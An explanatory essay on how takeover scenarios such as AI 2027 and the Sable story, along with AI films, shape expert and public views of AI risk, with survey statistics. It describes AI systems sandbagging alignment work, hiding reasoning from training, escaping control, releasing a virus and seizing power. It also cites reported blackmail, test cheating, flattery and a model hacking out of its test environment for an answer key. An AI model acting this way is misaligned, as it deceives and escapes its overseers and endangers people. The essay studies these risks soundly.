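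AI safety specialists are more worried about takeover, though they don't all agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe was a takeover by a misaligned system, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. Others stressed extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or people gradually losing power, dangers that fictional plots tend to leave out. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so the sample probably understates support for the takeover account.

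*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
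| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups largely agree on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether this matters, because many academics and engineers think people could simply turn the system off. The safety researchers' averages are rough because they appear to come from only seven people. Only about 10% of those Field emailed took part, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer.

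Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract describes them as the share who had "heard of" it, but this understates how many had, because the 63% who were unfamiliar with the term include people who had heard of it and knew nothing more. If 51% expect self-preservation drives and 21% know the standard argument for them well or fairly well, at least 30% expect the drives without knowing the argument that well.

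Field didn't ask where those people got the idea. They may have worked it out themselves, since the logic is simple, heard it from colleagues or in the news, or seen the films. Some respondents clearly thought films had influenced other people. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another complained that people imagine a rogue AI and overlook slow harm to society.

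People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that we can always turn AI off (*r* = −.30). Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger in public debate, such as *The Terminator*, may explain why some experts dismiss it. If so, fiction might make researchers less worried about AI by making the subject look silly. The correlation doesn't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

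### What researchers read

The closest thing to a study of how researchers' reading relates to their ideas is a set of interviews with 20 AI researchers in Britain. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) reports that literature influenced their choice of research topics and careers, their sense of community, their explanations of their work, their thinking about ethics, and their visions of future societies. One researcher in cognitive robotics had wanted to be Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Asimov's stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface but hadn't given them their research ideas.

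Threat models aren't on the list. The closest item is imagining future societies, for which the researchers mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about settling Mars and Iain M. Banks's Culture series, neither of which is mainly a warning about AI. Dillon also found that claims of a story directly inspiring an invention are rare and often less clear-cut than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story as people often say.

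Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard present the interviews as a pilot in *What AI researchers read*, the paper behind Dillon's article. They interviewed people who work on AI in general, not alignment researchers, and they didn't compare readers with non-readers. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether researchers who read different fiction expect different dangers.

Field's questionnaire would be a good starting point for a study of whether fiction has shaped the dangers researchers expect. Researchers could add questions about what respondents had read or watched before they entered the field, and ask them to explain in their own words how an AI catastrophe would happen. If films about AI shaped their expectations, respondents who grew up on them should describe more sudden revolts and fewer slow failures than colleagues of the same age and specialty who didn't.

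## Stories that researchers write to argue about AI risk

Some people who study AI takeover also write stories about it. The two best-known stories came out in 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from the first clumsy AI agents to superintelligence. In September, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that includes a long story about an AI named Sable. Yudkowsky had long warned against treating fiction as evidence, so he and Soares present Sable as an illustration of their argument, while Kokotajlo's group also meant its story as a forecast.

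### What a storyteller has to decide

A storyteller has to decide what a misaligned AI wants, who notices, and what they do about it, while an essayist can write that the AI "gains control" without saying how. In *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland says that many people talked about AI takeover without working out what one would look like. He and his co-authors wanted to work that out.

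Writing the scenario exposed at least one missing step that someone who simply recommended a long pause might not have noticed. Lifland and his coauthors wanted a hopeful ending in which the world slows down long enough to solve alignment, even if the problem turns out to be very hard. Lifland recalls that they tried for a while but couldn't write a realistic version, because the geopolitics were too implausible. In the hopeful ending they published, a delay of a few months happens to be enough.

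Still, failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it can't happen. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a follow-up to *AI 2027* in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group is recommending this course, not predicting it. It puts the chance of something similar happening at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

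In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story in which a routine machine learning experiment produces an AI that escapes and takes over. Gwern links many of the steps to real research papers, so a reader who doubts a step can check the source.

Stories may also reach people who would never read a technical argument. Lifland thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. He suspects that newcomers who found AI safety through *AI 2027* have a clearer threat model than other newcomers, though nobody has measured this.

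Stories are less likely to reach or persuade people who reject their premise. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, an essay by a professional writer of Jane Austen fan fiction, describes surveys of people who read novels about climate change. Readers who were already concerned became alarmed, but people who considered climate change a hoax seldom read the novels and didn't change their minds when they did.

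### The plot of *AI 2027*

In the scenario "AI 2027", an invented American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. By March 2027 the systems can do the work of its best programmers, and China has stolen a copy of one. By September a system called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only on questions with clear answers. As a result, Agent-4 has learned to value research and influence, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance.

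OpenBrain's researchers then find that when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. An employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. With China's leading company only two months behind, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

The story divides at this vote.

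| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Agent-4 | Designs a successor that serves its interests | Gives contradictory answers under questioning, and OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Later systems | Win the trust of the company and the government | Reason in English that researchers can read |
| Deal between the United States and China | Both countries' AIs are misaligned and secretly serve themselves | Only China's AI is misaligned |
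| Result | An AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Humans keep control, but very few of them hold the power |

AI 2027 has two endings, a race and a slowdown, and its authors considered the race more likely. Lifland, one of the authors, says they added the slowdown partly to show what success might require, and partly because a single ending would have made them seem more confident than they were.

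A sceptic can question many steps in AI 2027, such as whether training would produce goals like Agent-4's, or whether a government would give a system so much authority after a public scandal. This makes the story more useful to critics than one that says only that "the machines rise up". AI 2027 invited such criticism and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed that so few good ones appeared.

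### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which coauthor Eli Lifland thinks contributed greatly to the scenario's success. Most of the supporting evidence is in separate forecasts and expandable boxes. This separation may help, since strong facts can be less persuasive when mixed into a story.

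Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander presents the new scenario as the sequel to one Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo got many things wrong in the earlier scenario, but he anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports.

The story form also made the forecast in "AI 2027" harder to revise than a date in a spreadsheet. When the authors began writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all human work, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. His median had moved later by the time they published, but Lifland explains that they kept the original date because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

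Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't work either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the likelier option would never include such an event, but over two years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, and critics can fairly point out that each one is unlikely. Lifland thinks the group should probably have included more unlikely events.

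### Readers in government

According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Vance mentioned it in a May 2025 interview with *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Gyges concludes that the scenario failed to make Vance take a pause in AI development seriously. Gyges thinks only readers who already care a lot about AI safety would see the pause as the most important part of the story. The plot does give other readers a different lesson, since the main reason to continue development is that China is close behind. But Vance didn't dismiss a pause, which a supporter could count as a success.

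The interview is weak evidence for either view. American officials worried about competition with China long before 2025, and Douthat was the one who brought up a pause. The interview shows that a very senior official had read the scenario, but not that reading it changed his opinions.

### Grading the forecast

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including AI agents that companies found useful despite frequent mistakes. The race between American companies was closer than they had expected, with leads of up to two months instead of three to nine.

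At 65% of the pace, every stretch of the story takes longer by a factor of 1/0.65. The scenario's rapid takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends after 32 months:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By mid-2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the change may come from the group having dropped some older predictions and redefined others. It judged the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next section was less accurate, since it predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a single national effort, which apparently hadn't happened. The biggest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the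 survey the group used.

The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for general AI went from 2028 at publication to about 2030. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the changes followed outside criticism. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal with finding real problems in the group's model of when such systems will arrive, although he disagrees with titotal's view that such forecasting has little value.

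Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, so in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because a forecast can peak in one year and still put more than half of its probability on later years.

These grades are little evidence about whether AI will take over. The forecasters graded their own predictions, mainly those about computing power, coding and revenue. Someone could make those predictions by extending trends, without believing that AI will deceive anyone. One commenter on the first grading pointed out that claims about a model's hidden goals are much harder to score than its performance on a test. The events that matter most to the argument don't begin until September 2027.

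### The story of Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which isn't a dated forecast, a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 specialised chips. Sable reasons in a form its makers can't easily read. It works out that it would do better with more knowledge and resources, and finds a way to keep training from removing such thoughts.

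After Galvanic releases Sable to customers, the AI copies itself onto computers that the company doesn't control. It acquires money and recruits people, many of whom don't know they are working for an AI. Later it releases an engineered virus that causes cancers. People give AI systems more computing power in the hope of finding cures, and use robots to replace workers who have died or fallen ill. Sable eventually develops technology far beyond anything humans have, and everyone dies as it uses up the planet's resources.

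Much of the plot shows how software without hands could act in the physical world. Sable pays people to act for it, or tricks them into doing so, until it has machines of its own. Readers who assumed an AI would need an army of robots from the start learn that it might not.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing, but each detail is also another thing that has to happen for the story to come true. The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one alone. People often judge it to be higher, an error called the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

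In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

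The estimates for an invasion followed by a suspension of relations should have been lower than those for a suspension alone, because the countries could also have suspended relations for some other reason. The invasion probably raised the estimates because it made the break easier to picture. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Readers of *AI 2027* are in much the same position, since they see a takeover together with its causes.

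The earlier calculation for a plot with ten independent details also works for ten steps that depend on each other. If each step is 80% likely once the steps before it have happened, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening, so a reader could find every step likely and still be wrong to expect the ending. Each step would have to be about 93% likely for the whole story to have a 50% chance.

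Lifland's own estimates show how quickly added details make a story less likely. He recalls that the authors gave the AI's particular goals in their story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, because it could keep them alive so easily. If he would give the same estimate for an AI with those goals, the chance that an AI has them and kills everyone is less than 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, even if everything else in the race ending were certain.

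Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also mislead in the other direction, by making an event look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2%, but he won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than expected, so his odds at the sixth should be better than even. Similarly, an AI that has deceived its developers and copied itself elsewhere is probably capable enough to manage the next step. A critic can also make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

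### One route among many

Scenario writers usually reply that a story illustrates one of many routes to the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to dropping an ice cube into hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt without being able to predict where each molecule will go. If many different sequences of events lead to a takeover, the takeover can be likely even though each sequence is unlikely.

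For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a very capable AI acquires dangerous goals. If it does, it could take over by any of eight routes, each with a 10% chance, and no two of them can both happen. Then

chance of one particular route = 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

chance of a takeover = 0.3 × (8 × 0.1) = 24%

A novelist who describes one route to an AI takeover will probably be wrong about the details, but a takeover is eight times as likely as that particular story. If a critic showed that the novel's route was impossible, the chance of a takeover would fall only from 24% to 21%.

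But all the routes depend on the AI first developing dangerous goals. If the chance of that were 5% instead of 30%, the total would fall to 4%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 5%. Showing that a virus like Sable's wouldn't work would therefore weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case only a little, but showing that training rarely produces dangerous goals would weaken it a lot.

Other writers have described some of the alternatives. Steven Veld's *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, which is closer to how the real race looked by then. Such variants help show which parts of a plot matter. But when several writers share an assumption, their scenarios aren't independent evidence for it.

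### Parables and evidence

The most direct attack on the book concerns that shared first step. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables where readers need evidence. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

Critics point to the chapter that explains why AIs would acquire dangerous goals. It contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI named Mink, but almost no research on real AI systems. The critics want a theory that makes predictions about present systems, so that an experiment could show it is wrong. They don't demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

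Yudkowsky and Soares had partly answered this in the book's online supplement, which lists six kinds of real AI behavior. For instance, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. They argue that they would expect such behavior if training gives AIs strange drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. They consider a model's friendly conversation weak evidence of its goals, because companies train it to talk that way.

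Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are very human, so these cases count against the idea that AIs have alien minds. They also think the argument about friendliness would justify suspecting anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence there is no reason to think so. (This is also a parable, and it makes their point well.)

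A story about Mink can explain what it would mean for training to go wrong, but the critics are right that it can't show how often real training does. Whether an AI's drives are alien or human matters less than the critics suggest, though. One commenter on the essay observed that a very powerful AI with ordinary human selfishness could also be dangerous.

Evidence from real systems has since grown. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. The model got past its makers' barriers much as Sable does, though apparently only to get a better result on the test. Barnett and colleagues already accept that this kind of cheating is a real risk, but they doubt that it leads to extinction.

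Some critics expect a long period in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, like a large company such as Microsoft today. Developers could find and fix problems during that time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fixes must then work the first time on a far more powerful system. Their story about an AI called Sable can't settle this, because they decided that Sable would succeed. *AI 2027* does include a warning, but people's response to it is also invented.

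### Takeover stories as training data

Developers train AI models on text from the internet, so some researchers worry that models will learn from takeover stories how an AI is supposed to behave. Gwern used this idea in a 2022 story in which an AI reads an old web page about a treacherous AI called Clippy and starts to play the part. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a model cheated more after training on invented documents that described Claude as a frequent cheat but didn't show how to cheat. Further training removed the worst of the cheating. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides the strongest evidence. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved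 AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. The researchers added large numbers of artificial documents, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of one famous story, which makes up a tiny share of a commercial model's training data. The results suggest that developers could offset such stories by adding text about AI that behaves well, without asking anyone to stop publishing them.

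## Whether people who watch AI films fear AI more

A scenario such as *AI 2027* reaches a few million readers, while most American adults have seen a film about a dangerous machine. The best known is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer called Skynet decides that people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends a killer robot back in time to murder the mother of the future resistance leader. Surveys show little sign that people who watch more of these films are more afraid of AI, and in some surveys the viewers are more hopeful than everyone else.

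### What stories about AI show

In 2017 and 2018, more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and artists met at four workshops in Cambridge and London to discuss how people portray AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) presents their conclusions, which mostly concern Britain and other English-speaking Western countries.

Machines in these stories usually have humanlike bodies. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own shape. The machines also often do human jobs, such as translating or serving. Films need actors, and audiences can follow an actor's face more easily than a computer's decisions. Skynet has no body, but the picture most people know from *The Terminator* is the robot with the metal skeleton. Many British news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety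 with that picture.

The stories also tend towards extremes. Participants at the workshops discussed a scheme by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal that pairs each great hope for AI with a fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| AI cures disease and ageing, so people live much longer | People lose their humanity |
| AI frees people from work | People become obsolete |
| AI entertains people and keeps them company | People no longer need each other |
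| AI provides powerful new means of defense | AI enslaves or destroys people |

Skynet fits both halves of the last row, because the military builds it for defense and then loses control of it. Whether a story is hopeful or frightening often depends on whether people keep control of the AI. Gabriel Recchia analyzed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

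Stories about disasters are easier to sell than stories with happy endings. A story about a perfect world is dull because nothing goes wrong in it, and studios prefer to fund films that resemble past successes. This helps explain why *The Terminator* had five sequels by 2019.

Even so, fewer than half of AI films may be about a threat. For the doctoral project *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, Hammele sorted 71 feature films by plot. The films came from Europe, North America and Australia between the 1970s and the 2010s. The counts in the table are those reported in *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024), and they add up to 70, not 71.

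| Plot | Films | Details |
|---|---|---|
| An AI threatens people | 29 | The whole of society in 15, individuals in 14 |
| An AI escapes people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it | 21 | The AI resembles an adult in 11, a child or teenager in 10 |
| A person and an AI have a relationship | 20 | Romance in 13, friendship in 4, parent and child in 3 |

Only 15 of the 70 films (21%) have an AI that endangers society as a whole, as Skynet does. In another 21 films, the audience is supposed to side with the machine against the people trying to shut it down or change it. Someone who learned about AI only from those films might think it cruel to switch one off.

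The count weights famous and obscure films equally, so it doesn't measure what audiences saw. Hammele also left out films about cyborgs, which may have removed some killer machines. In the threat films from the 1970s to the 1990s, the danger came mostly from physical strength, while in those from the 2010s it came more from cunning, manipulation and connections to other machines. The later films are closer to the threat models of alignment research.

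Films also show a narrow range of people making AI. *Who makes AI?* (2023) examined 142 influential AI films from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 AI researchers in 86 of them. Only nine of the researchers were women. According to the University of Cambridge, the team behind the study thinks films such as *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* encourage people to see AI as the work of lone male geniuses. In reality, large companies build the most powerful systems, and alignment researchers worry that competition will lead these companies to take risks, a danger that is hard to show in a film about one man in a laboratory.

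Japanese fiction may show friendlier AI than Western fiction does. The Royal Society contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat it describes as the usual image of an intelligent machine in Japan, but this comparison is based on workshop participants' judgment rather than a count of stories. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* (2026) describes a Japanese study that found fictional AIs acting as tools, supporters, companions and equal partners, and sometimes pursuing their own goals. It doesn't give the share of stories in each group, so the size of any difference from Western fiction is unclear.

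### How years of viewing could change a person's picture of AI

According to cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in the 1970s, people who watch a lot of television slowly come to see the real world as more like the world on the screen. Gerbner and Gross mainly studied violence, which is much more common in television drama than in most people's lives, and found that heavy viewers tended to overestimate their chances of encountering it. In the theory, the effect comes from seeing the same kinds of events for years, so no single program has to persuade anyone.

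The original theory concerned television as a whole. Brewer and Cuddy (2025) explain in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* that later researchers argued that genres matter too. A person who watches four hours of cookery programs a day learns little about robots, so a study of beliefs about AI should ask about science fiction viewing specifically.

The theory doesn't clearly predict that science fiction fans will fear AI more than other people do. If most of what they watch resembles *The Terminator*, they should. But they also see *Star Trek*'s loyal android Data, and Hammele's count suggests that AI is a threat in well under half of the plots.

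Surveys can also miss an effect that nearly everyone shares. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If one viewing of *The Terminator* made people slightly more afraid and later films added little, heavy and light viewers would give similar answers. Even people who have never seen the film may know its robot from the news.

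Many experts assume that films affect how much people fear AI. Academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the public would probably associate AI with a robot uprising from science fiction. Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reviewed nine studies in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. But they searched specifically for work on negative stereotypes, so they were likely to miss any evidence that stories make people more hopeful. Larger surveys don't support such a simple conclusion.

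### People who think screen AI is realistic

In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans chosen to match the population in age, education and gender (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Of these, 455 agreed that entertainment media represent AI realistically, 175 disagreed, and the rest gave no clear answer. The table compares those who agreed with those who disagreed, using percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

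| Belief | Screen AI is realistic | Screen AI is unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

(The first two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer about relationships or optimism.)

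The odds of a belief are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For a takeover, the calculation is

(108 / 347) / (33 / 142) = 0.311 / 0.232 ≈ 1.3

In the first row, the odds ratio is 4.0, but one group is less than three times as likely as the other to hold the belief (42% versus 15%).

Nader and colleagues conclude that people who find screen AI realistic are more likely to expect apocalyptic robots (24% versus 19%), but their counts don't support this well. They report a *p*-value of .005 for the difference, whereas a standard test on those counts gives about .19, so chance could easily have produced it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, about 0.9 to 2.1, includes 1, which would mean no difference. The differences in optimism and in willingness to bond with an AI are much larger and very unlikely to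 be due to chance.

Respondents may also have been thinking of different films. When asked about particular films, 54% said the AI was realistic in *Her*, where a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. Only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films, and almost half called them unrealistic. Someone who was thinking of *Her* when they called screen AI realistic would naturally find a relationship with an AI more plausible.

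People who find AI films realistic don't necessarily watch many of them, and their beliefs about AI may come first. Someone who already expects machines to take over has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Nader and colleagues came closer to measuring exposure by asking people where they got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who named the news. Respondents could tick any number of sources and AI abilities, so some of these links may exist only because certain people tick more boxes.

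The researchers had also shown clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and that person thought it would look nothing like the films. The participant expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimize some product, a scenario much closer to a threat model from alignment research than to Skynet.

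### People who watch a lot of science fiction

A better test is to measure viewing directly and question the same people twice. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

In the first survey, researchers asked people what came to mind first when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that those who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. This fits the British focus groups, in which people often brought up science fiction as a joke or shorthand.

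Another 13% described AI as something that could get out of control or do serious harm. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to answer this way, but people who followed technology news were. Those who followed technology news were also more likely to describe AI as a source of progress, so they may just have had more to say about it.

Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI by asking people about developing it, spending public money on it and banning it, then averaging the answers on a scale from 0 to 4. They predicted each person's support in the autumn from how much science fiction they watched, adjusting for support in March, news use, politics, age, education and other factors. People who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.06 points higher than people who rarely watched it. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.24, so a large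 increase in opposition linked to watching science fiction is unlikely over those months.

This result is weaker evidence about the effects of earlier viewing. If a man of 50 had a lasting fear from seeing *The Terminator* in 1984, it was already part of his attitude in March 2020. The researchers adjusted for that attitude, which removed this part of the effect. They tested whether science fiction fans changed their minds over six months, but cultivation theory is about much longer periods.

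Brewer and colleagues also looked for combinations of habits that mattered. The table shows the support their model predicts in the autumn.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about new technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

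Science fiction fans who followed the news became more favorable to AI, and fans who often talked about technology became less favorable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news coverage may have made films about menacing AI seem exaggerated. They also suggest that frightening machines are a better subject for conversation than helpful ones, so talking may have reinforced the fear.

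The last figure in the table, 1.77, is less alarming than it looks because the model's coefficients imply that it applies to someone who watches science fiction and talks about new technology nearly every day but hardly ever follows news about it. There can't be many such people. For someone who does all three nearly every day, the same coefficients predict support about 0.09 points higher than for someone who does none of them. Adding the three combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in support, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of them.

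### Why a frightening film can raise hope

In some surveys, people who watch science fiction are more enthusiastic about technology, including technology that goes badly wrong on screen. In February 2024, Brewer and Cuddy asked 1,015 American adults about two hypothetical technologies: mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable.

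People who watched more science fiction more strongly supported mind uploading (a correlation of .39) and terraforming (.30). They were also more likely to believe that people will develop these technologies, with correlations of .17 for mind uploading and .25 for terraforming. Total time watching television and films had almost no relation to any of these answers, so genre seems to matter more than total viewing time.

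After Brewer and Cuddy adjusted for news use, age, politics and other factors, people who watched science fiction nearly every day still supported mind uploading more than people who rarely watched it, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For terraforming, the difference was about 0.5 points, and it was almost entirely associated with how absorbed people said they felt in science fiction. However, the researchers gave everyone who rarely watched the genre an absorption score of zero, so the score partly measures viewing.

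These results are surprising given the plots of *Black Mirror*. In one episode, two dead lovers reunite as uploaded minds in a simulated town. But in others, a man keeps uploaded minds as servants, and museum visitors repeatedly electrocute an uploaded mind. Viewers might be expected to want such technology banned.

One explanation, from David Kirby, who studies science in film, is that a film can make an invention seem possible and even desirable by showing it working and people using it, much as an engineer's prototype does. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) is a horror film about virtual reality, yet Kirby argues that it created enthusiasm for developing the technology. Viewers could see what virtual reality might be like, and they may have blamed the characters for the disaster.

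*The Terminator* could similarly leave a viewer more convinced that people can build a thinking machine, but still quite sure that sensible engineers wouldn't give one control of nuclear weapons. Believing that a technology is possible is different from fearing it, and researchers can't distinguish the two by asking only whether people support AI. Someone might support AI research because they think a powerful machine is coming and want their own country to build it first.

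Brewer and Cuddy's results are a reason not to assume that a dark story gives people a dark view of the technology in it. But the researchers didn't ask about the dangers of AI, so the results don't show that science fiction makes people less afraid of an AI takeover.

### Interest in technology and the news

A simpler explanation for the link with support is that people who like technology choose to watch science fiction. If interest in technology has a correlation of *a* with viewing and *b* with support, and viewing has no effect at all, the correlation between viewing and support will be

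*r* = *a* × *b*

To produce the .39 correlation for mind uploading, *a* and *b* would both have to be about .62, since .62 × .62 ≈ .38. Interest in technology would have to be strongly correlated with both variables. It may well explain part of the .39, but it probably doesn't explain all of it without other causes, such as age. Younger people were more favorable to both technologies.

Interest in technology could also hide an effect of films on fear. Suppose enthusiasts watch more science fiction, and this alone would create a correlation of +.10 between viewing and support for AI. If the films also reduced viewers' support, and this on its own would create a correlation of −.10, researchers would find no relation. The films could therefore have frightened viewers who started out unusually keen on AI and still produced the near-zero result in the 2020 survey. Only randomly assigning people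 to watch or not watch can separate the effect of the films from that of prior interest.

News habits are more consistently related to attitudes than science fiction is. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI over six months than people who rarely followed it. Of the 114 American news stories about AI that the researchers coded from those months, 55% presented it as progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. In the 2024 survey, people who followed more science news were also more supportive of both inventions. But people choose their news, as they choose their films, so interest in technology could explain these links as well.

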